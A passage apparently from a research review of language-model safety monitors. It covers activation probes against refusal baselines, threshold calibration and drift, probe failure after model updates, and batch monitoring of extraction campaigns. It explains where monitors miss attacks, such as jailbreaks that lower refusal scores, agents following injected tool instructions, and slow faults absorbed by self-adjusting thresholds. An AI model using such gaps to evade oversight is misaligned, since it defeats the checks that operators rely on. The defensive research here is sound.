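| Mistral | 36% | 32% | 42% | 10% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the change closed the gap for SAA but lowered detection of the other eleven families by six or seven percentage points. On Llama-2, detection of the other families fell no more than it did with the control. On Mistral, detection got worse for every family, including SAA, which the change was meant to help detect. Someone who checked only SAA on the Llama models would have judged the change a success and might have deployed it on Mistral too.

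When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the reference set at random and kept the same test prompts, SAA detection on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Out of about 50 random seeds for each model, the one used in the released version of MTK had the best average AUROC on three models and the second best on the fourth. They draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose the seeds, but published results from a single reference set are a weak guide to what an operator will get with another.

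### Strong ranking, weak alarms

Gao tested activation monitors on four benchmarks and fixed each threshold before looking at the test data. Results were fairly good on two benchmarks, one for detecting high-stakes conversations in McKenzie and colleagues' data and one for predicting whether a model is about to refuse. The monitors combined activations with features of the visible text.

| Benchmark | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting |
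|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Coming refusals | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |

Part of the shortfall comes from cautious thresholds. Gao required 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate would stay within its limit, and the high-stakes benchmark had only 69 benign calibration cases, so the threshold was the highest of their scores. The actual false-alarm rate was 0.7%, far below the 5% allowed. For refusals there were 372 such cases, and the cautious threshold reduced the activation monitor's detection rate only slightly, from 74.8% with an ordinary 5% threshold to 71.9%.

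Adding activations to the text features improved detection on both benchmarks. At the 5% setting, the combined monitor caught 26 percentage points more of the high-stakes cases than the text features alone, and 11 points more of the refusals. The text features for high-stakes cases were only word statistics, though, so a better text classifier might have closed some of the 26-point gap.

Results were much worse on the third benchmark, AgentDojo, in which an agent reads tool output containing a hidden instruction and the monitor has to predict whether the agent will follow it. Gao ran each case up to ten times. One monitor, which averaged activations over the whole prompt, had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual runs, but at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once.

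That contrast needs some care because the AUROC compares single runs, whereas the detection rate compares the highest score from a case's unsafe runs with a threshold set on the highest scores of safe ones. Gao had also designated this monitor as secondary in advance. The primary monitor, which used the last token, had an AUROC of 0.803 and caught two of the 38 cases. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and labels the result as insufficiently supported. The secondary monitor's failure to catch any of the 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, which would still be poor.

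At the 10% setting, the primary monitor caught 20 of the 38 cases but raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases with a safe run, or 18.7%. The combined monitor raised 15, or 20%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. Both sets came from the same benchmark and used the same attack, but differed in what the user had asked the agent to do, so a threshold can fail without a move to a new country or product. Activations did not help here either, since a monitor using only visible information, including forecasts from a larger language model, made the same decisions on the 38 cases as the combined monitor.

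On the last benchmark, which tests web-browsing agents, the activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874. Gao set no threshold because there were only 23 independent benign calibration cases, too few even for a 10% limit.

Another experiment suggests that some of the gap comes from how people train monitors. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to rank cases well only at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its detection rate rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach failed at 5%, where detection fell from 72% to 57%, and Gao had already seen the test results, so the approach is worth pursuing but not yet established.

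### Judging the request or predicting the refusal

A chat model's refusals can be treated as a monitor with its own detection rate and false-alarm rate, and they require no extra computation. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested 38 monitors on 15 open models to see whether activation monitors catch more than refusals do.

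A score might measure how harmful a request is or how likely the model is to refuse it. On ordinary data the two nearly coincide, because well-trained models refuse most harmful requests. They diverge exactly when a monitor is needed. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer makes refusal less likely, so any score based on the likelihood of refusal also falls, though the request is no less harmful.

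To tell which of the two a monitor measures, Mishra and colleagues used prompts on which models disagree. Suppose model A refuses the first of two prompts and answers the second, while model B does the opposite. If the monitor's score reflects only the request, it ranks the two prompts in the same order on both models, so it agrees with one model's decisions and contradicts the other's. If it reflects each model's plan, it agrees with both. For a pair of models, they compute

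Π = (AUROC for A's refusals from A's score) + (AUROC for B's refusals from B's score) − 1

using only the prompts on which A and B disagree. A score that ignores the model gives exactly 0. The model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal gives 0.45.

The token position where the monitor reads activations makes a large difference. The main example was Latent Guard, a published detector that measures whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. Its Π was 0.04 at the last token of the user's request and 0.23 at the last token before the reply, after the fixed markers that open the model's turn. Activations at the first position mostly reflect the model's judgement of the request, while those at the second reflect its plan for the reply.

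The detection test used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts with misleading wording. Some harmful requests included a respectable justification or were wrapped in a jailbreak, and some harmless ones asked for things like a plan to "assassinate procrastination". For each model, Mishra and colleagues set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically about 24. The figures are medians over the 15 models.

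| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | – | 32% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 44% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 0.62 | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 0.81 | 32% |
| Small neural network, end of the request | 0.81 | 36% |
| Word-frequency classifier (TF-IDF) | 0.75 | 24% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.79 | 33% |
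| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 0.81 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 0.81 | 40% |

Comparing 44% with 32% overstates the typical gain, because these are medians of different columns. Model by model, the median gain was 7.4 percentage points, and the gain was clearly positive on 12 models and clearly negative on none. All of the gain must come from harmful prompts that the model answered, but a prompt counted as answered whenever the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases. In an audit of 135 such replies, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals that used different wording. Much of the monitor's apparent gain therefore comes from recognising refusals better than the phrase list does, though not all of it, because some of the replies it flagged did comply fully.

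The results from all 38 monitors support the same reading. On these reworded prompts, every monitor with Π of at least 0.25 beat the refusals, by a median of 4 to 10 points. Every monitor with Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3 points over them, and no monitor had Π between those values. A linear probe applied just before the reply did worse with more harm labels, although more labels should improve a judgement of harm. It beat the refusals by 8 points with 100 examples of each class and lost to them by 2.5 points with 2,000.

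An operator might still want such a monitor to predict refusals early and with very little compute. It is weaker as an independent check on the model, because it can miss harmful requests that the model also fails to refuse. When a request was framed as fraud prevention, Gemma-3-12B explained how people fabricate invoices, and Latent Guard did not flag the request at either position. Llama Guard 3 missed it too, but over the whole set it improved on the model's refusals by 6.8 points, nearly as much as Latent Guard did, without any access to the monitored model.

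Activation probes applied at the end of the request did about as well as text-only classifiers trained on the same 4,000 examples. Their one clear advantage was on harmful requests with a persuasive justification, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear text classifier's, and the difference held on all 15 models. Every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on unaltered prompts of the kind used in training, so an operator could not have predicted these results from those scores.

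### The choice of benign prompts

Mishra and colleagues also set the threshold on ordinary harmless prompts, as an operator might. With a false-alarm rate of about 1% on those prompts, the monitors flagged 30–40% of the harmless reworded ones. Llama Guard 3, which reads text, flagged 37%, so the problem is not specific to activations. At the same thresholds, the activation monitors flagged 72% of the persuasively framed harmful requests that the models had answered. That figure alone does not prove that activations reveal harm even when a jailbreak works, because the monitors also flagged many harmless reworded prompts.

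Setting the threshold on harder benign prompts does not settle the comparison, because benign prompts can be hard in different ways. With the threshold set only on harmless prompts containing alarming words, the linear probe at the end of the request beat the models' refusals by 47 points. At that threshold, it also flagged 59% of harmless questions in jailbreak wrappers, while the models refused 4%. With the threshold set on the wrapped questions instead, the probe did 8 points worse than the refusals. Claims that a monitor beats a baseline at a given false-alarm rate therefore need a description of the benign traffic. Kramár and colleagues included a change in benign traffic when they tested Google's Gemini probes, using non-coding benign prompts for validation and coding prompts for one of the tests.

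### Better results for high-stakes probes

In contrast to these results, McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe only on synthetic conversations, and it ranked real ones well. Its mean AUROC was 0.916 across six datasets not used in training, which included medical reports, posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful replies. It far outperformed a classifier based on word frequencies. Probes on smaller models did nearly as well, scoring 0.913 on a 27-billion-parameter model and 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter one.

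A few things could explain the difference. Mishra and colleagues read activations at single tokens, which had worked poorly for McKenzie and colleagues, and nobody seems to have repeated the refusal comparison with a probe that combines all the tokens. Stakes may also be easier to recognise than harmful intent, since someone writing about chest pain isn't trying to hide it. And the six datasets, though unfamiliar, were not designed to mislead. On prompts that were, the probe made the same sort of mistake as the other monitors. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the word "emergency" was removed.

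Even where the probe ranked examples well, its scores were not on the same scale across the six datasets. It mostly underestimated the stakes, and by different amounts on different datasets, so a single threshold would correspond to different levels of stakes. Its scores were least reliable on the mental-health posts, where its ranking was also poor.

Bajwa and Poesio partially replicated this work in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), with less encouraging results. They trained similar probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the same synthetic data. On real conversations between people and an assistant, AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28, and the probe that learns which tokens to weight reached 0.755. The original probe on the 70-billion-parameter model had reached about 0.96 on the same source. Model size alone probably doesn't explain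 the difference, given the 0.887 above. Bajwa and Poesio also used less than half as much training data, ran the model at reduced numerical precision and left out the formatting tokens, and any of these might matter.

### What a new threshold can repair

Recalibration moves the operating point along the ROC curve, which the scores already determine. If scores shift in the new traffic but harmful cases still score above benign ones, a new threshold is enough to correct for the shift. *SpecGuard* (2026) gives an example for backdoors. It monitors how often a model accepts the tokens that a smaller model drafts for it. On clean prompts, the average acceptance rate ranged from 0.68 for news summaries to 0.83 for school mathematics, so no single threshold suited both. Prompts with the trigger averaged far below either, and the AUROC was 0.874 even on summaries, the hardest case.

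*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), a study of a physical system, gives the clearest before-and-after figures. Its method identifies ships by small peculiarities of their radio transmitters and raises an alarm when a ship is unknown. A threshold set for 5% false alarms gave 20.9% when the researchers reused it at least ten days later. After they reset it using known ships from the first 4.7 hours of the new recordings, it gave 5.3% false alarms on the rest and caught 88.8% of unknown ships. Resetting it with less data, the first tenth of the known ships' signals, made it raise too few alarms, so false alarms fell to 2.2% and detection to 71.4%.

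The new calibration data must cover the ways traffic will vary. For factories, Deng advises recalibrating after a change of camera, lighting, tooling or material, using a sample taken under the new conditions. For language-model services, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examined tests for detecting groups of accounts that together try to copy a model. Thresholds set on early weeks raised alarms in 12% of later normal weeks instead of the intended 1%, partly because later weeks contained more extreme individual users. Shuffling individual accounts to simulate more weeks did not help, because it destroyed the clusters and trends found in real weeks. Resampling whole past weeks worked better, but only one of the tests then kept its false alarm rate within 1%.

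Changing the threshold cannot separate scores that overlap. For example, when Latent Guard was applied at the end of harmful and harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrappers, the share of harmful prompts it missed and the share of harmless ones it flagged added up to between 0.78 and 0.96 on every model, where random guessing gives 1. Moving the threshold mostly exchanges one error for the other. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a text-based detector of prompt injections scored some harmless documents so high that the threshold had to be at the top of the scale to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%. Even when tuned on benign documents from the same source as the test data, the detector missed more than 98% of the attacks.

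*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes that controlling false positives places no limit on the share of unsafe cases missed, so a detector can have the correct false-alarm rate and still miss many of them. An operator needs harmful examples to measure that share, and an operator who has them is often better off retraining the detector. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled conversations from the new setting improved their probe's ranking, which changing the threshold cannot do. However, half of the 32 were high-stakes, and examples of a rare kind of misuse would be harder to find.

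Live traffic is also unlabelled. Suppose an operator sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of all recent requests, and 2% of those requests are attacks. Even if every attack scores above every benign request, the new threshold catches only half of the attacks.

### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Some monitors recalibrate after every observation. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses the simplest rule, in which q is the threshold, α the intended alarm rate and e is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 if not:

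qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α)

With α = 1% and a step size η of 0.1 standard deviations, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.099 standard deviations and each observation without an alarm lowers it by 0.001. As long as the threshold stays within bounds, the long-run alarm rate must equal 1%, whatever the scores do. This follows from the arithmetic of these updates, so it would hold even if the detector measured nothing useful.

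A lasting fault that raises every score by δ produces about δ/η extra alarms in total, and the alarm rate then returns to normal even if the fault continues. A shift of one standard deviation produces ten extra alarms. If scores instead creep upward by c at each observation, the alarm rate settles at α + c/η. A creep of 0.0001 standard deviations per request gives an alarm rate of 1.1%, although the scores have moved by ten standard deviations after 100,000 requests. Adaptive baselines in industrial plants absorb slow faults in the same way.

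An operator could still notice the extra 0.1%. Atarmla shows that the alarm rate of such a monitor fluctuates much less than the usual binomial formula implies, because each alarm makes the next one less likely. In this example, if the scores are independent, the standard deviation over 10,000 requests is about 0.02 percentage points, not the 0.1 that the binomial formula gives. The excess would therefore stand out to an operator who used the right formula.

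But a harmless drift at the same speed would produce the same excess. Suppose a monitor has to tolerate benign drift of up to v per observation in either direction. If a fault pushes the scores up at 2v while benign drift pushes them down at v, the scores rise at v, exactly as they would under a tolerated drift with no fault. No rule that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases, however long it runs. The same problem arises with any slower fault, so an operator needs other evidence to identify these faults, such as a regular review of a random sample of conversations.

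## Experiments on monitors left in place when the model is updated

Tehabsim and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the traffic. An update changes the model instead, so the probe and threshold that suited the previous version may not suit the new one, just as an old control chart may not suit a plant that has been partly rebuilt. The experiments below test this by running the same prompts through a model before and after an update.

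### Quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained four kinds of linear probe on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes conversations, personal data, and requests the model ought to refuse. Duan then applied the probes unchanged after routine updates to the models. The experiments covered twelve updates, six layers and five versions of each probe, giving 2,520 combinations, excluding quantised versions of Gemma that nobody had published.

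Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, freezes the weights and trains small matrices that the model adds to them. An operator can keep these matrices separate or merge them into the weights. QLoRA trains such matrices on an already quantised model. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and treated a probe whose AUROC ended below 0.70 as unusable.

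| Update | Combinations | Large drop | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all methods | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The contrast is unsurprising, because quantisation is designed to preserve the model's behaviour and fine-tuning is meant to change it. Separate and merged LoRA damaged almost the same combinations, which suggests the damage comes from the new weights and not from how the operator serves them. However, all 1,680 fine-tuning results come from only eight training runs, four on each model. Repeating one of the fine-tunes with other random seeds gave similar results, but fine-tunes on other data might not.

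The personal-data probes were the most fragile. They had a large drop in 57% of combinations, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes conversations and 8% for refusals. Part of this difference comes from the way Duan counted. The personal-data probes started with a median AUROC of 0.85 and the refusal probes with 0.99, and a fall of 0.05 means different things at those two levels. If benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and their means are d standard deviations apart, then

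AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, uses this formula to convert AUROC into separation. By the same conversion, a fall of 0.05 removes 19% of the separation for the personal-data probes but 35% for the refusal probes, so a refusal probe has to deteriorate much further before it counts. The median falls amount to about 31% and 8% of the separation, so the personal-data probes were more fragile by this measure too. One reason may be that some of the fine-tunes taught the models to remove personal data from text.

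Small drops in AUROC could hide larger drops in detection rate at a strict threshold. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 AUROC, but their detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. The 12-point figure is noisy because each test set had at most about 150 benign prompts, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows only one or two false alarms.

Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Most of the information the old probes had used was still in the activations, but the old probes were measuring the wrong direction.

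### The ranking holds while false alarms multiply

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests what happens to a threshold already in use when the model is updated. Shire and Kim trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then applied each probe, with its threshold unchanged, to the updated model. They did this for 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, using two datasets for two of the updates and one for the rest, for a total of 18 tests. They re-split the benign prompts 1,000 times and averaged the results, so that the findings would depend less on which prompts were used for calibration.

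The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so all 18 probes still worked by Duan's criteria. The table shows seven of the tests.

| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
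| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat model | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, first to second fine-tuned version | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio of 17.4 is an average over the re-splits, so it differs from the ratio of those two rates.) The service with a million requests a day would have about 151,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. The last row is more dangerous because half of the detections disappeared, but so did nearly all of the false alarms, so nobody would complain.

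In nine of the tests, the probe came from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant, and the prompts were plain text. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of these. The other nine tests were mostly updates from one chat model to another, with prompts in the chat format. The rate doubled in two of them and fell by more than half in one. Updates between chat models may well be safer, but this comparison can't establish that because the two groups also differ in prompt format.

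The direction of the change is also hard to predict. Shire and Kim first averaged activations over all the user's tokens, and the update from Llama-3-8B's chat model to Llama-3.1-8B's doubled the false-alarm rate. When they repeated the second group with probes on the last token only, the same update halved it. They had also chosen the layers again, which may have contributed to the difference.

In a more controlled experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on either general instructions or data meant to make models safer. With the safety data, the false-alarm rate missed its target by five to seven times as much as with general instructions, measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over layers. This gap appeared within 25 training steps. At the worst layer, 25 steps on one safety dataset raised the rate to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for general instructions.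 They think that safety training moves benign prompts towards the probe's "harmful" side, but they ran each fine-tune only once and did not establish the cause.

AUROC fell much less here than in Duan's experiments, even after LoRA, where the median change was about −0.009, compared with −0.037 in Duan's. Shire and Kim don't explain this, but two differences in method may account for some of it. Their main results come from the layer where each probe had worked best before the update, whereas Duan included every tested layer. At other layers in Shire and Kim's data, AUROC fell by up to 0.106. Duan also read only the last token. When Shire and Kim did the same in the second group, the largest fall in AUROC grew from 0.004 to 0.048.

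### Shift and spread

Shire and Kim explain most of the changes in the false-alarm rate with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. In their two-moment model, an update turns each benign score x into

x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. The predicted false-alarm rate is the share of these new scores that reach the old threshold.

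Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and harmful scores with a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose an update then changes benign and harmful scores in the same way.

| Change to every score x | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 37% | 0.921 |
| x + 0.5 | 3.4% | 57% | 0.921 |
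| x + 1 | 9.2% | 75% | 0.921 |
| 1.25x + 1 | 14.4% | 83% | 0.921 |
| x − 0.5 | 0.24% | 20% | 0.921 |

AUROC stays the same because none of these changes alters the order of the scores. The fourth row is close to the Mistral-7B result, where the false-alarm rate reached 15% and the detection rate 79%.

A modest shift has such a large effect because few benign scores lie above the threshold and many lie just below it. The effect is larger for stricter targets. A shift of 0.5 multiplies a false-alarm rate of 5% by 2.5, a rate of 1% by 3.4 and a rate of 0.1% by 4.8. In Shire and Kim's tests, the rate at least doubled or halved in 11 of 18 cases with a 1% target and in 6 of 18 with a 5% target. But a looser target isn't safer in every way. They also found that the old threshold missed a 5% target by more than calibration noise alone would explain in six of seven updates, compared with two of seven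 for a 1% target, partly because a 5% threshold is less noisy to begin with.

They registered predictions for the two-moment model before they had any scores from the second group. Its predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73% for a model that allows for a shift but no change in spread. Many of those combinations hardly changed, which makes them easy to predict. On the 22 that did change, the two models' rates were 77% and 41%, so the spread matters. The two-moment model takes its means and standard deviations from the updated scores, so it can describe what an update did but cannot forecast what the next one will do.

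Tsatsos found a similar pattern with probes trained on four base models. The probes' AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 when Tsatsos moved them to chat models or to models fine-tuned on the reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. But at their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless, alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models.

Tsatsos also measured how far each update had rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts, and found angles between 17° and 35°. In the simplest case, a probe that is 30° off keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation, which would lower the AUROC in the example above only from 0.921 to 0.890. The probes on the reasoning models did better than this rule predicts, and the angle did not predict the change in AUROC. Measuring how much the activations have moved is therefore a poor substitute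 for testing the probe.

### Checks that need no new labels

An operator who has kept the calibration prompts can run them through the updated model and count how many now reach the threshold. Shire and Kim compared this count with three other checks. Their estimated-rate check uses the means and standard deviations of the stored prompts' scores and assumes normal distributions. With a threshold T, it computes

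G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

and raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. For the fourth row of the example, G is about 14. The AUROC rule raises an alarm if the probe meets either of Duan's two criteria, and it needs labelled prompts kept from before the update. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test asks whether the stored prompts' scores have changed their distribution in any way at all.

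They tried the checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group, and counted a combination as damaged if its false-alarm rate had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of false alarms | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

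The AUROC rule is almost useless for this purpose. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test misses the fewest damaging updates, but it also raises an alarm for nearly half of the harmless ones, because it tests for any change in the scores, including real changes that are too small to matter. By a rough calculation, with 1,000 scores on each side and the usual 5% significance level, the test starts to react at a shift of about 0.15 standard deviations. A shift of that size raises a monitor's false-alarm rate only from 1% to about 1.5%. The rate doubles at a shift of about 0.27 standard deviations.

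About two thirds of these combinations had damage, which is probably a higher share than most operators would see. If one update in ten did damage, half of the alarms from the estimated-rate check would be real, compared with about a fifth of those from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. A false alarm here does little harm, because the operator only has to check the threshold more carefully.

The direct count makes mistakes because it depends on so few prompts. Out of 1,000 benign prompts, only about ten score above a 1% threshold. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number needed. To measure a false-alarm rate p to within a relative error r, with about 95% confidence, an operator needs approximately

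n = 4/(r²p)

benign prompts. For a 1% rate, that is 1,600 prompts for an error of 50% either way and 6,400 for 25%. The estimated-rate check uses every score, not just the highest few, but its answer can be wrong if the distribution has a heavy tail.

Operators with many monitors may want to know which to check first. Duan trained a model to predict the fall in AUROC from facts available before anyone tests the update, such as the layer, the type of update and the geometry of the old activations. When an operator can recheck only 30% of the monitors, choosing them by the model's ranking catches up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods do. However, the model predicts only changes in AUROC, and the results above suggest that a monitor it ranks as safe could still have a badly wrong threshold.

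### Resetting the threshold and realigning the activations

The simplest repair is to reset the threshold using the stored benign prompts. In the nine tests of the first group, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. Results from a single set of 1,000 prompts are less exact. As with MTK, the new threshold lowered the detection rate. For Mistral-7B, it fell from 79% to 35%, slightly below the 40% from before the update.

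Berlin's method does this for every threshold at once. After each release, it converts the detector's raw scores to a scale with fixed meanings, so that 0.3 always corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% and 0.5 to 0.1%. Teams that use the scores can then keep their thresholds unchanged. In a test on credit-card fraud, the actual rates at those two thresholds were 1.02% and 0.10%. The test confirms that the conversion is accurate, but it used only one version of one detector, so it did not include an update.

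A new threshold is not enough if the ranking has deteriorated, but Duan repaired such probes by realigning the activations. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map that turns each new activation into the old one as closely as possible, and applies the map before the old probe. Realignment repaired all 111 of the 216 combinations that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a probe passed if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but recovery was often nearly complete. For personal data, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. As expected, the repair failed when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations.

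Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, also found that probes on small models still in training fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps. A linear map with a constant offset restored the probes in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so training must also have stretched or skewed the activations.

Realignment does not always correct the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim tried realignment on their 18 tests and nine fine-tunes, keeping the old threshold. They fitted the map either by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, or as a pure rotation with an offset. AUROC stayed high, as it had without any repair. The false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases after ridge regression and in 13 of 27 after the rotation.

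This is possible because the map minimises the average error over all prompts, while a 1% threshold depends on the highest few benign scores. Regression tends to pull predictions towards the mean. If a map shrinks every score in the earlier example by 10%, AUROC is still 0.921, but the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and the detection rate from 37% to 28%. Shrinkage can't be the whole explanation, because a rotation doesn't shrink anything and still missed the target in about half the cases. A rotation also can't undo stretching, which fits Dingeto's result. An operator who realigns the activations should therefore reset the threshold afterwards.

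Another approach is to make the probe less dependent on the exact coordinates. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors, and train the probe on those angles. An update that rotates all the activations together leaves the angles unchanged, although a shift would still change them. On two Qwen models, these probes lost less AUROC than ordinary ones after quantisation, LoRA and QLoRA. Transferring them to an unrelated model was less reliable. A transferred probe for predicting whether a mathematical solution will be correct had an AUROC of only about 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with 0.78 for a probe trained on that model. Even if a probe still ranks examples well after an update, its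 threshold would again need to be checked.

### Stored prompts and live traffic

Stored prompts also help with fault isolation, because they let an operator distinguish a change in the model from a change in its users. A frozen model gives the same prompt the same score, so if a stored prompt's score has changed, the model or something around it has changed. Differences in hardware are too small to interfere with this comparison. When Shire and Kim ran one unchanged Mistral model on two types of graphics processor, the ratio of the two false-alarm rates stayed between 0.9995 and 1.0029 at every layer.

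| Scores on stored prompts | Scores on live traffic | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Changed | The inputs |
| Changed | Changed | The model first, then the inputs |
| Changed | Unchanged | The model, with a change in traffic that happens to offset it |

For example, suppose a monitor flags 1.0% of both stored prompts and live traffic before an update, and 3.0% of the stored prompts and 4.5% of live traffic afterward. The update then accounts for 2.0 percentage points of the rise in live traffic, and the difference between current traffic and the stored prompts accounts for the other 1.5. This split depends on which model is used to compare the two sets of prompts. If the monitor flags only 1.2% of current traffic when run on the old model, the new traffic alone would have added 0.2 points, and most of the rise comes from how the new model handles the new traffic. It is therefore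 worth running both versions on both sets of prompts before the operator deletes the old model.

Live traffic alone can be misleading. One of Shire and Kim's repairs sets the new threshold to flag the same share of traffic as the old one did. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% at the time of the update, the detection rate fell to between 21% and 32%, because the repair adjusted for a change in the inputs as if it were a change in the model.

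The operator has to keep the prompts, not just their scores, and decide what else to hold fixed. An update often brings a new chat format or new standing instructions along with new weights. This happened in three of Shire and Kim's tests, and they could not separate the effects. Running the stored prompts through the new weights in both the old and new formats would separate them. The stored prompts also need to resemble real use, for the same reason that thresholds set on curated prompts failed on real users. If they are all in English, the monitor may miss a change in how the model handles Portuguese. Shire and Kim also showed that an attacker who controls the update or the stored prompts can reduce detection, so operators need to protect both.

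Neither comparison can show whether a change is harmful. The fine-tunes that disturbed the probes most in Shire and Kim's experiments used data meant to make the model safer. A harmful fine-tune might shift the stored scores just as much, or hardly shift them if it only added a backdoor. To judge whether a change is harmful, someone has to read a sample of the conversations or the updated model's answers to harmful test prompts.

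## Experiments on monitoring streams of prompts instead of single prompts

Most of the monitors described so far score each prompt separately, so they cannot use the kind of evidence that Shewhart found in the order of measurements. Researchers have therefore tested monitors that examine a window, a group of consecutive prompts from one account or one week.

### What a window shows

Some attacks consist of many prompts that each look ordinary. For example, someone who wants to copy a model can send it thousands of ordinary questions and train a second model on the answers. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* simulated such campaigns in real chat traffic. Fifty accounts together sent about 1,640 mathematical questions a week, and no account sent more than a typical user. Monitors that checked each account separately caught the campaign in at most 1% of weeks,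 while a test for groups of accounts whose topics were unusual when taken together caught it in 93%. In 17 later weeks that were not used in the design, three versions of the group test caught it 86% to 100% of the time, with about 2% false alarms.

Jailbreaks can leave a similar trail. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) cites evidence that automated attackers can keep revising a jailbreak until it gets past even the strongest single-prompt defences. A monitor may not flag the final version, but the traffic also contains the earlier failed attempts.

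### Dilution

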